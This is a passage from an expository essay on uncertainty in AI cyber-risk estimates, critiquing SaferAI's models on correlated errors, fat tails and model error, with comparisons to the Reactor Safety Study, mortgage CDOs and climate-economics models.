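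The comparison was vulnerable to this because the two sets of ranges came from different sources. SaferAI's modellers built the baseline ranges from crime statistics, industry reports and case studies, with a specialist's review, while the simulated experts supplied the with-AI ranges. The difference between the means therefore reflected both the effect of AI and a difference in how the two sources expressed uncertainty. This problem also affected some of the seven scenarios in which the total rose. In the models of data theft, network access sales and website attacks, some factors fell for the same two reasons, but increases in other factors outweighed those falls. As a result, some of the reported increases are probably too small.

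Reporting the medians as well as the means would help expose the problem. A better solution would be to ask the experts how many times larger AI makes each quantity, and multiply a draw from the baseline by a draw from their answers. The uncertainty in the baseline would then carry over to the estimate with AI. Probabilities would need a slightly different method to keep them below 1.

The published charts also leave out part of the uncertainty in the comparison. Their error bars show the middle half of the distribution with AI, divided by the mean of the baseline, as if that mean were known exactly. To illustrate the danger, the National Academies committee considers two independent risks that have the same median and are each uncertain by a factor of about 6. Their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 13, so it would be wrong to call the risks equal. The estimates with and without AI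 have many causes in common, which should make their ratio less uncertain than that, but the baseline's uncertainty still needs to be included.

### Averages and extreme losses

The ranges in SaferAI's models describe uncertainty about averages. For example, an expert's range for the damage per attack shows how far the mean across all such attacks might be from the best guess, not how much individual attacks vary. The simulation has only one loop, so it does not add that variation later. Murray and colleagues mention a second loop as a possible extension, which they left out to keep their first version simple.

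An estimate of the average cost of an attack should account for the worst cases, but people find this hard when they have rarely or never seen one. If 99 attacks cost $0.5 million each and the hundredth costs $100 million, the mean is about $1.5 million, three times the cost of a typical attack. An expert who has seen only typical attacks will probably give an estimate that is too low and a range that is too narrow.

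Ransomware is partly like this. According to figures cited by Murray and colleagues, US victims of LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, paid an average of about $53,000 per attack, while the group's largest demands worldwide ran to tens of millions. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates the total risk when losses have fat tails, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. The PERT distribution may add to the problem because it allows nothing above its maximum. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. The present models can give the probability that the *average* annual harm exceeds that amount, but not the probability that harm in a particular year does.

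Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, though they think the models can already help set priorities and judge the direction of change. Judgments of direction also call for caution, because in the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk, that result came partly from differences in how the ranges were drawn up.

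## When the errors of different stages are linked

The simulation gave the fraud developer a mean annual loss of $49 million and a 30 percent chance of exceeding its threshold. It treated the errors in the four estimates as independent, but in an AI assessment they often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the evaluators missed much of the model's ability, in which case every factor is twice its estimate. If nothing else is uncertain, the annual loss is either $20 million or $320 million, because doubling all four factors multiplies the loss by 16. The mean is $80 million. A developer who gave each factor a separate 20 percent chance of being doubled would calculate a mean of about $41 million, and would put the chance that all four are doubled at 1 in 625 instead of 1 in 5.

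SaferAI's cyber models assume the benchmark scores are accurate. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of weak elicitation, if included, would matter more than any other parameter. Weak elicitation would also lower the estimates in every scenario, so adding up more scenarios would not average the error away.

Abilities also tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing malware and therefore probably good at helping the malware avoid detection. Anyone who underrates the model on one step of an attack is likely to underrate it on the next. SaferAI's experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, but this does not help if all their estimates are too low for the same reason.

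When the same panel estimates every stage, any bias its members share affects the whole calculation. SaferAI draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves the differences between experts. But if all nine underestimate AI, the draws won't show it.

Sometimes one factor changes another. More criminals will attempt a fraud if it usually works, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this link. Links can also work in the other direction, as when heavy losses lead banks to tighten their checks.

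### What correlation does to the fraud estimate

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (in exactly opposite directions) through 0 to 1 (in perfect step). When errors are correlated, adding the variances of the logarithms is no longer enough, because each pair of factors contributes a further term:

variance of the sum = sum of the variances + 2 × sum over all pairs of (correlation × standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

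When all *n* factors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this becomes

variance of the sum = *n* × variance of one factor × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The last bracket is the same correction that evaluators apply to related test questions. For four factors with a correlation of 0.5, it equals 2.5, so the variance of the logarithm of the annual loss rises from 1.78 to 4.46. The standard deviation rises from 1.34 to 2.11, and the 90 percent interval widens from a factor of 9 in each direction to a factor of 32.

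| Correlation between every pair | Combined spread | 90 percent interval for annual loss | Mean | Chance of exceeding $40 million | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $2.2 million to $180 million | $49 million | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 16 | $1.2 million to $322 million | $83 million | 34% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32 | $0.6 million to $645 million | $186 million | 37% | 3% |
| 1 | 81 | $0.25 million to $1.62 billion | $709 million | 40% | 7% |

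The mean grows more than fourteenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of exceeding the $40 million threshold rises by only 10 percentage points. The median is $20 million in every row, so that chance cannot rise above 50 percent, however wide the distribution becomes. If the threshold were $10 million, correlation would lower the chance of exceeding it from 70 to 60 percent. The chance of a loss far above the median is much more sensitive to correlation, as the last column shows.

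The mean rises so much because it depends on how large the extreme losses are. With a correlation of 1, half of the $709 million comes from cases with annual losses above $25 billion, which have a probability of only 0.4 percent. A loss of that size would take roughly 600 criminals making 60 attempts each, with a 12 percent chance of success and each success causing a $6 million loss. Anyone who finds that combination impossible has reason to doubt the $709 million mean.

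Negative correlation narrows the range. Suppose the number of criminals and their chance of success had a correlation of −0.5, and the other factors were independent. The spread would then fall from 9 to 6.7, the same reduction as learning one factor exactly.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, had to account for linked failures. It was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor meltdown. No commercial reactor had melted down, so the analysts estimated it from the failure rates of individual parts, using AND and OR rules like those in SaferAI's models. Reactors have duplicate equipment, and if each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million, provided the failures are independent. But a fire, an earthquake or a maintenance mistake could disable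 both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The commission later appointed a group of seven, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the meltdown probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small. They had no time to work out a better figure, but they blamed the understatement on thin data, poor statistics, uncertainties that the analysts had not carried consistently through the calculation, and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures.

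Their most striking example concerned control rods, which slide into a reactor's core to stop the chain reaction. The analysts wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. The arithmetic in the review implies that a single rod failed once in 10,000 times. The analysts considered two models:

- If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times.
- If 1 percent of single-rod failures have a cause that disables all the rods, all three fail once in a million times.

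The analysts then multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the independent model absurdly optimistic and saw no reason to treat the two models as equally far from the truth. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would have been about one in 2 million, 500 times as high.

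The analysts also turned a millionfold disagreement between models into a point estimate by taking the square root. Lewis and colleagues list the control-rod uncertainty among those not carried through to the final result, along with uncertainty about how the reactor's containment might fail and how radiation affects health.

During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the entire rapid-shutdown system failed. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, the reviewers put the probability of failure at about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down quickly, four to five times the study's estimate. One event is weak evidence, but it was the kind of shared failure that the independent model treated as practically impossible.

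The analysts examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, without adding any uncertainty for differences in design. If they were wrong about those two, the error would carry over to the other 98. But they also did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the estimate too high.

An assessment can therefore exaggerate a risk and still understate the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had probably done both. It estimated that the study's mean was 12 times too high and its 90 percent error bars were 13 times too small.

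### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers. The bottom layer absorbed the first defaults, and the layers above it lost money only if many more loans defaulted. Banks then pooled the middle layers of many such deals and divided the new pool into layers, creating securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The top layers often received the highest credit rating, but their actual safety depended on how likely borrowers in different places were to default together.

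An invented example shows how repackaging can magnify a small error. A bank makes ten loans in each of ten cities, and each loan has a 5 percent chance of default. In each city, a middle layer fails if three or more of the ten loans default. The bank pools the ten middle layers and sells a new top layer, which fails if three or more of the middle layers fail.

Suppose analysts treat the loans as independent, but house prices actually have a 1 in 200 chance of falling nationwide, and if they do, each borrower has an 80 percent chance of defaulting. Defaults are slightly rarer the rest of the time, so the overall rate is still 5 percent. The correlation between any two loans is only 0.06.

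| Event | If the loans are independent | With a correlation of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One loan defaults | 5% | 5% |
| One city's middle layer fails | 1.15% | 1.42% |
| The repackaged top layer fails | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 200 |

The mistake doesn't show up in the default rate on individual loans, and the middle layers fail only about a quarter more often than expected. The top layer, however, fails 30 times as often as expected. Pooling loans across cities protects investors against local bad luck, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the nationwide fall that the analysts left out.

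*The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, also found in simulations that repackaging greatly magnified small errors in the estimated probability and correlation of defaults. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12 percent chance that a top-rated CDO would default within five years, but about 28 percent did. Correlation explains only part of the gap, because lenders had also relaxed their standards and individual borrowers defaulted more often than the agencies had assumed.

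### Adding the common cause to the model

If assessors know why the errors are linked, they can include the cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from each node to the ones it influences. The probabilities at each node depend on the values of the nodes with arrows leading to it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when the cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable, and illustrate the method with phishing.

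The fraud developer could add a node for the model's true general ability, with arrows to all four factors. Each run of the simulation would first draw a value for this node and then draw the factors from distributions that depend on it. A high value would tend to raise all four factors together.

Suppose the shared parent accounts for half the variance of each factor's logarithm. Every pair of factors then has a correlation of 0.5, and the annual loss is again uncertain by a factor of 32. But the parent now causes 80 percent of the variance in the result, because its effects on the four factors add up, while the factors' separate errors partly cancel. If better testing established the model's true ability, the spread would fall from a factor of 32 to a factor of 4.7. The developer could not have discovered this by examining the four factors one at a time.

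A developer can also update a network with new evidence. If the first police reports showed criminals succeeding more often than expected, the developer would raise its estimate of the model's ability, and the network would adjust its estimates of the other three factors.

The numbers are hard to find. Someone has to estimate how strongly the parent affects each factor, and the information needed grows quickly with the number of parents. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination of the parents' values. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so the fraud developer could not simply draw arrows from criminals to losses, from losses to tighter bank checks, and from those checks back to criminals.

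Sometimes a network already captures part of the link. Murray and colleagues note that tying the estimates in the nine cyber models to benchmark scores accounts for some of the correlation between steps, since a more capable AI makes several of them easier. The models still treat each step as a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets into a computer network but leaves identifiable traces counts as a complete success, even though those traces may make the later steps harder.

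### Copulas

Assessors who expect factors to move together but can't identify the cause can use a copula, a mathematical rule that links the experts' distributions for those factors without changing any of them. With the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, a computer draws one number for each factor from a set of correlated bell curves, converts each number to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the factor's own distribution. One draw might put the number of criminals at its 90th percentile and their chance of success at its 80th.

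The developer could estimate the correlation by asking an expert one more question: "If you learned that there were 300 criminals, the top of your range, what would your new median be for their chance of success?" An expert who still says 2 percent thinks the two quantities are unrelated. With the lognormal ranges in this example, an answer of 3.5 percent implies a correlation of 0.5, and 6 percent implies a correlation of 1.

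Every pair of factors needs its own correlation, and *n* factors have *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The fraud example has six pairs, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues consider this growth a strong practical reason to keep models small. They found that most current AI risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. They also warn that modelling the links can add parameters so uncertain that doing so is no longer worthwhile.

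The choice of copula is another assumption. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one factor is above its 95th percentile, there is about a 24 percent chance that a second one is too. At the 99.9th percentile, the chance is only about 5 percent. The most extreme values therefore rarely occur together, which is the wrong pattern if the common cause is something like a nationwide fall in house prices. Other copulas keep the extremes linked, but assessors seldom have enough data on extreme cases to choose between them.

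SaferAI considered both methods. Murray and colleagues explain shared parents and copulas but leave them out of the cyber models for simplicity, and they cite computational reasons for not linking every node to every other. SaferAI has also argued that copulas would give experts more parameters to estimate, and it is not sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm from poor estimates. This is a reasonable defence of a first version, especially since the experts already had many questions to answer. However, leaving out a correlation amounts to setting it to zero, and for abilities that tend to improve together, zero is probably a worse guess than 0.3 or 0.5. SaferAI could rerun the simulation with a few common values for the correlation, as in the table for the fraud example, without asking the experts for more work.

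### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

For cases like the control rods, where theory is so uncertain and data are so scarce, Lewis and colleagues recommended carrying an upper and a lower bound through the later stages instead of a point estimate. Assessors can calculate such bounds without knowing how the errors are linked, because the probability that several events all happen cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If three control rods each fail once in 10,000 times, the chance that all three fail is between zero and 1 in 10,000.

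That range is safe but hardly informative, and the reviewers warned that bounds are useless if they are too wide. The fraud example has more useful bounds. If the four ranges are right, the mean annual loss must be between $20 million, when the errors cancel perfectly, and $709 million, when they rise and fall together perfectly. A developer could pass the model without estimating any correlations if its limit for the mean was $1 billion, but would have to find out how the errors are linked if the limit was $40 million.

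## When the models themselves are wrong: the case of climate economics

The bounds on the mean fraud loss, $20 million and $709 million, hold only if the four ranges are right and the annual loss is the product of those four factors. The developer can widen a range it doubts, but a wider range does not account for a kind of fraud that the formula leaves out. Climate economists have argued about this problem for much longer than AI risk modellers have. Since the early 1990s they have chained together models of emissions, warming and economic damage, and US officials have used the results to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations.

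### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a regulation

Economists call such a chain an integrated assessment model. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, sets out the usual stages. The modeller projects emissions, works out the resulting concentration of greenhouse gases, converts that into warming, and estimates how much the warming will reduce economic output. Because most of the damage lies decades ahead, the modeller then discounts it to a present value. The best-known result is the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Modellers find it by running the chain with and without the extra ton and comparing the damage.

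In 2010 a US government working group ran three of these models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) and settled on a central estimate of $21 a ton. It raised the estimate to $33 in 2013. For a regulation that prevents 10 million tons of emissions, the increase adds $120 million to the estimated benefit, which could decide whether the regulation appears worth its cost.

Each stage adds uncertainty to the results of the stage before. The climatologist Stephen Schneider called this a "cascade of uncertainty" in 1983, and Ann Henderson-Sellers called it an "uncertainty explosion" in 1993. *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty*, part of the 2001 report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, includes both terms. It states that nobody had yet coupled the probability distributions for all the stages from emissions to the value of the damage. When researchers instead fed the upper and lower limits of one stage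 into the next, the final range was usually too wide to help anyone plan. Multiplying four upper limits in the fraud example had the same effect.

The cascade also includes choices between models. Four emissions scenarios, 20 climate models and 10 crop models make 800 combinations before anyone varies a parameter. Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, point out that even the largest international modelling projects can't run every combination. They suggest that planners who need only a worst case, such as flood barrier designers, can follow only the extreme branches, although experts may disagree about which extremes are plausible.

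### The discount rate

Two prominent economists used integrated assessment models and reached very different conclusions. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, found that governments should at first cut emissions only slightly, which implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, called for immediate and drastic cuts, which implied more than $200. Pindyck traces the gap to their inputs, and the discount rate was among the most important. A simple version of the formula is

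discount rate = δ + η × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate of time preference, δ, measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Stern set δ at about zero and η at 1, while Nordhaus set them at 1.5 percent and 2. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, Stern's discount rate is about 2 percent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 percent. Damage of $1 million 100 years from now is then worth $138,000 today on Stern's assumptions and $4,700 on Nordhaus's.

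More climate data would not settle this disagreement, because Stern chose δ on ethical grounds and Nordhaus chose it to match the behaviour of financial markets. A modeller could give δ a probability distribution and simulate it with the other inputs, but the result would average two moral views and hide the choice between them. Reporting the social cost of carbon at several discount rates keeps that choice visible. The US working group used 3 percent for its central estimate but did not claim that this was the correct rate.

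### Feedbacks and damage

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warming has effects that cause further warming, and a simple model by the scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker combines them in a feedback factor *f*:

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*)

A factor *f* of 0.4 gives 2°C of warming, 0.6 gives 3°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Warming rises more steeply as *f* increases, so by Jensen's inequality, calculating warming from the average *f* underestimates the average warming. If *f* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the average warming is 4°C, not the 3°C given by the average *f* of 0.6.

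Roe and Baker assumed that *f* followed a bell curve, and the US working group adopted their distribution after adjusting it to fit 22 published studies. Those studies implied about a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 7°C. Pindyck thought even this distribution overstated what scientists knew, because nobody could say whether *f* followed a bell curve, and he cited a view that the true sensitivity might be unknowable. That view now looks too pessimistic, since the IPCC concluded in 2021 that the sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C.

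Pindyck mainly criticised the next stage, the damage function, which converts warming into lost economic output. He argued that modellers had no theory or data from which to derive it. Existing studies covered small temperature changes over short periods, so they could not show what several decades of severe warming would do. Modellers therefore chose a convenient curve and adjusted it to give small losses for small amounts of warming.

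Damage curves that give similar losses for mild warming can give very different losses for severe warming. The table uses a simple version of the DICE function, in which the share of output that survives is 1 ÷ (1 + *a* × warmingᵏ). Each row uses a different power *k*, with the coefficient *a* set so that the loss at 4°C is always 4 percent.

| Power *k* | Output lost at 2°C | Output lost at 4°C | Output lost at 8°C |
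|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 4% | 73% |

Suppose a modeller chooses a power of 2 and runs a Monte Carlo simulation in which the coefficient *a* is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. The 90 percent interval for the loss at 8°C is 5 to 33 percent. In the simulation, the probability of a loss of 73 percent or more is about 1 in 60,000, although the modeller has no evidence against a power of 6. Simulation carries parameter uncertainty through to the result but leaves out model error.

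The modeller could let the power vary too, which turns part of the model error into parameter uncertainty. That works only for alternatives the modeller has thought of, and some of those do not fit the equation. DICE, for example, reduces the level of output in a hot year, but Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that higher temperatures reduce the growth rate instead. Cutting growth from 2 to 1.9 percent a year leaves the economy 9 percent smaller after a century than it would have been.

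The choice of probability distribution can matter as much as the choice of equation. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, recalls an earlier test of three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance. The amount society should pay to avoid the warming varied greatly depending on which distribution was used. He concluded that economists learn nothing from running simulations with arbitrary distributions in an arbitrary function.

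### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman thought the extreme outcomes might outweigh everything else in the calculation. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the difficulty of learning about rare events. Researchers who estimate a distribution from limited data are unsure how wide it is, and this uncertainty makes extreme values more likely than a single bell curve would suggest.

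Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance that the quantity exceeds 9 is about 1 in 1,500, compared with about 1 in 35,000 for a single bell curve with the same overall variance. Weitzman calls a distribution "fat-tailed" if its extremes become rarer more slowly than exponentially. The lognormal distributions in the fraud example meet this definition, although their means are finite.

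A sufficiently fat tail can make the expected loss depend almost entirely on the worst cases. If a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the expected loss as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and so on. The expected loss is therefore infinite unless something caps the losses. The effect is even stronger in Weitzman's model, because an extra dollar becomes more valuable as a catastrophe makes people poorer. To get a finite answer, he had to assume how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. That assumption could matter more than the discount rate.

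For his climate example, Weitzman took the 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He put the eventual chance of warming above 10°C at 5 percent and of warming above 20°C at 1 percent, and called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look too high given the IPCC's narrower range from 2021. This matters for the practical importance of his theoretical point to climate policy, though not for the point itself.

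Economists call Weitzman's result the dismal theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman had raised an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) wrote that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Pindyck considered catastrophe the main reason to cut emissions, but noted that a fat tail does not by itself justify a large cut. Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities an economist should consider when giving advice. An AI developer faces the same question when it decides whether a risk assessment should include a disaster that nobody can estimate.

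### How modellers answered the critics

Defenders of integrated assessment models replied that every model is a simplification and that officials need some estimate. They added that an expert who rejects formal models still relies on a mental one, which nobody else can inspect. Pindyck answered that large models give guesses a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" and let a modeller obtain almost any result. He preferred to ask economists and climate scientists which catastrophes were plausible and roughly how likely they were, much as analysts had assessed the risk of nuclear war.

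Pindyck's alternative is also a model built on subjective probabilities, but it is short enough for readers to see the guesses. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes a passage in which he says that integrated assessment models can help people understand how the climate and the economy interact, and recommends varying the key parameters one at a time instead of running a Monte Carlo simulation. He also compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, so he does not treat ignorance as a reason for delay.

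Other researchers tried to improve the chain. In 2017 the US National Academies advised the government to divide the calculation into separate modules for population and economic growth, climate, damage and discounting, and to carry uncertainty from each module to the next. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) followed this advice and estimated a mean social cost of $185 a ton, with a 90 percent interval from $44 to $413, using a near-term discount rate of 2 percent. The official US figure at the time was $51.

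This was the complete cascade that the IPCC had found missing in 2001. It also answered part of Pindyck's objection, because its damage module drew on newer research into particular kinds of harm. But the module covered only temperature-related deaths, crop losses, energy use and sea-level rise. The interval from $44 to $413 therefore describes uncertainty about those four harms, and does not include what the omitted harms would add.

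The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar figure, $190, in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates, in an executive order that criticised their basis in empirical science. That May the White House budget office told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a law plainly required it. Leaving it out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. According to Pindyck, even economists who expect only mild damage would put it at around $10 a ton.

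### The chance that the argument is wrong

An assessor who can't list every alternative model can still allow for the possibility that the chosen one is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is really the risk *if* the argument behind it is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

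Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if so. The calculated risk contributes about 1 in a million and the possible flaw adds 10, so the total is about 11 in a million. If better engineering reduced the calculated risk to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would reduce the total to about 6 in a million.

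A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, they look separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations:

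P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

If these probabilities are 99, 95 and 99 percent, there is about a 7 percent chance that something is wrong. Each kind of failure has happened before. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at only 20 to 40 million years because his theory of how it cooled left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of an error in passing results from one stage to the next, when one team's software supplied figures in imperial units and another team's software expected metric ones.

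Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a US collider at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it calculated. Two researchers found a flaw in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although people could only observe a planet that had survived.

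When the researchers corrected the argument, however, the estimated risk fell to less than 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the chance of harm if the argument fails may be tiny. That chance is also the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to give it for a collider. The formula is most useful for showing how small that number would have to be for the calculated risk to be reliable.

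Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, but it will usually raise an estimate of 1 in a billion because almost any other value is higher. This reasoning is much weaker for a moderate risk, such as the fraud developer's 30 percent chance of exceeding its $40 million threshold. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the formula has missed a type of fraud that would add $500 million a year. The chance of exceeding the threshold would rise only from 30 to 37 percent, but the mean annual loss would roughly double, from $49 million to $99 million. Model error can therefore matter to a developer that cares about expected loss even when the calculated probability is not small.

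### What AI risk models leave out

Risk modellers can use a leak term to give unlisted routes a probability of their own. For a step with several possible methods, the formula becomes

chance of success = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the two listed methods have chances of 30 and 20 percent, a leak of 1 percent hardly changes the total of 44 percent. If each has a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the same leak raises the total from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. A leak term therefore matters most where the modelled risk is lowest, as Ord and colleagues' formula also suggests.

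By setting the leak to zero in their cyber models, Murray and colleagues left out alternatives to a single method as well as routes that bypass a whole series of steps. In their model of ransomware against small companies, a 2 percent chance of bypassing the sequence would raise the success rate of attacks made without AI from 6.4 to 8.3 percent. Nobody knows the right value, but only setting it to zero means assuming that the list of routes is complete. Assessors could estimate it roughly by counting how many past attacks followed a route that earlier threat models had missed.

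Whole scenarios can also be missing. SaferAI's method combines types of attacker, target and attack, and its example categories give 560 combinations. The modellers discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and model a small selection of the rest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours attacks that have been common in the past. It would tend to miss, for example, an AI agent using a self-spreading program to attack driverless cars. They think the bias may be acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. This argument is weaker for longer forecasts or when AI abilities change faster.

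Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such a bound can help an official decide which attacks to defend against first, and if it exceeds the acceptable limit, the total risk is too high. But if the combined loss from nine scenarios is below the limit, the total could still be above it. Even the lower bound is reliable only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

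AI risk estimates could be too high if defenders adapt. Most AI risk models keep the target's defences fixed, but real defenders respond to an attack within hours and change their practices from month to month. If banks halved the criminals' success rate after six months, a fraud loss of $20 million for the year would fall to $15 million. Criminals would then change their methods too, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Similarly, Pindyck considered economic damage the most speculative part of a climate model partly because nobody knows how well people will adapt to a hotter world.

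Jackson and colleagues mention that modellers can represent these responses by dividing the year into periods, adding a rule for how defenders react, or simulating individual attackers and defenders. All of these methods need more parameters, and data are already scarce. Frequently updating a simple model may be more practical, although workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep it up to date.

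### Several models instead of one

Weather forecasters and climate scientists often run an ensemble, a set of models built or configured differently, and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues think this may be the most defensible approach for AI risk. If the results differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. If one safeguard reduces the risk more than another in all the models, officials may be able to act on that ranking even when the estimates of total loss differ widely.

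To combine an ensemble, modellers can use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the best predictor:

P(outcome) = sum over all models of (weight × P(outcome according to that model))

Suppose the fraud developer has three models, which put the chance of exceeding $40 million at 30, 15 and 60 percent. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 31.5 percent. This is close to the developer's original 30 percent, but reporting it alone would be misleading. Smith and colleagues warn that the mean of an ensemble can hide separate clusters of results and smooth away the extremes that planners most need to see.

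The weights are also harder to estimate than in meteorology. Weather forecasters can check their models against new observations every day, but AI risk modellers have few or no outcomes to check theirs against, so the weights are themselves expert guesses.

Shared assumptions limit the benefit of adding more models. Averaging ten equally good models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 68 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 26 percent if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging any number of models would do no better than averaging two independent ones.

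The three models behind the US social cost of carbon shared inputs of this kind. All three took climate sensitivity as an input, and the working group gave them the same distribution for it. Their damage functions were not fully independent either. Nordhaus justified his partly by an IPCC estimate that 4°C of warming would cost 1 to 5 percent of output, and Pindyck found that the IPCC had taken this estimate from a survey of integrated assessment models. Agreement between the three models therefore partly reflected the results of earlier models.

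AI risk models could easily repeat this pattern. Ten teams might build ten different attack models but use the same benchmark scores, obtained with the same weak elicitation. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can give the same answer and both be wrong. The EA Forum's *Model uncertainty* similarly notes that weighting several models does not help if none is appropriate.

Arguments that could fail only for different reasons offer much better protection, just as duplicate reactor pumps do when no single fault can disable both. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for this kind of independence. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. Its second, in case the first was wrong, was that stable black holes made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in dense stars, and those stars would not have survived as long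 as astronomers observe.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate modellers can rely on physics for the middle of their chain. They know why carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can test a climate model against past temperatures. AI risk modellers have no comparable theory connecting a benchmark score to what a criminal will achieve, so their uncertainty becomes large at an earlier stage. An AI threat model as a whole is more like the damage function than like the rest of a climate model.

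The discount rate, however, hardly matters for an AI assessment that covers one year. Raising it from 2 to 5.5 percent lowers the present value of a loss a year away by about 3 percent. It would matter only for harms with very long-lasting effects, such as human extinction.

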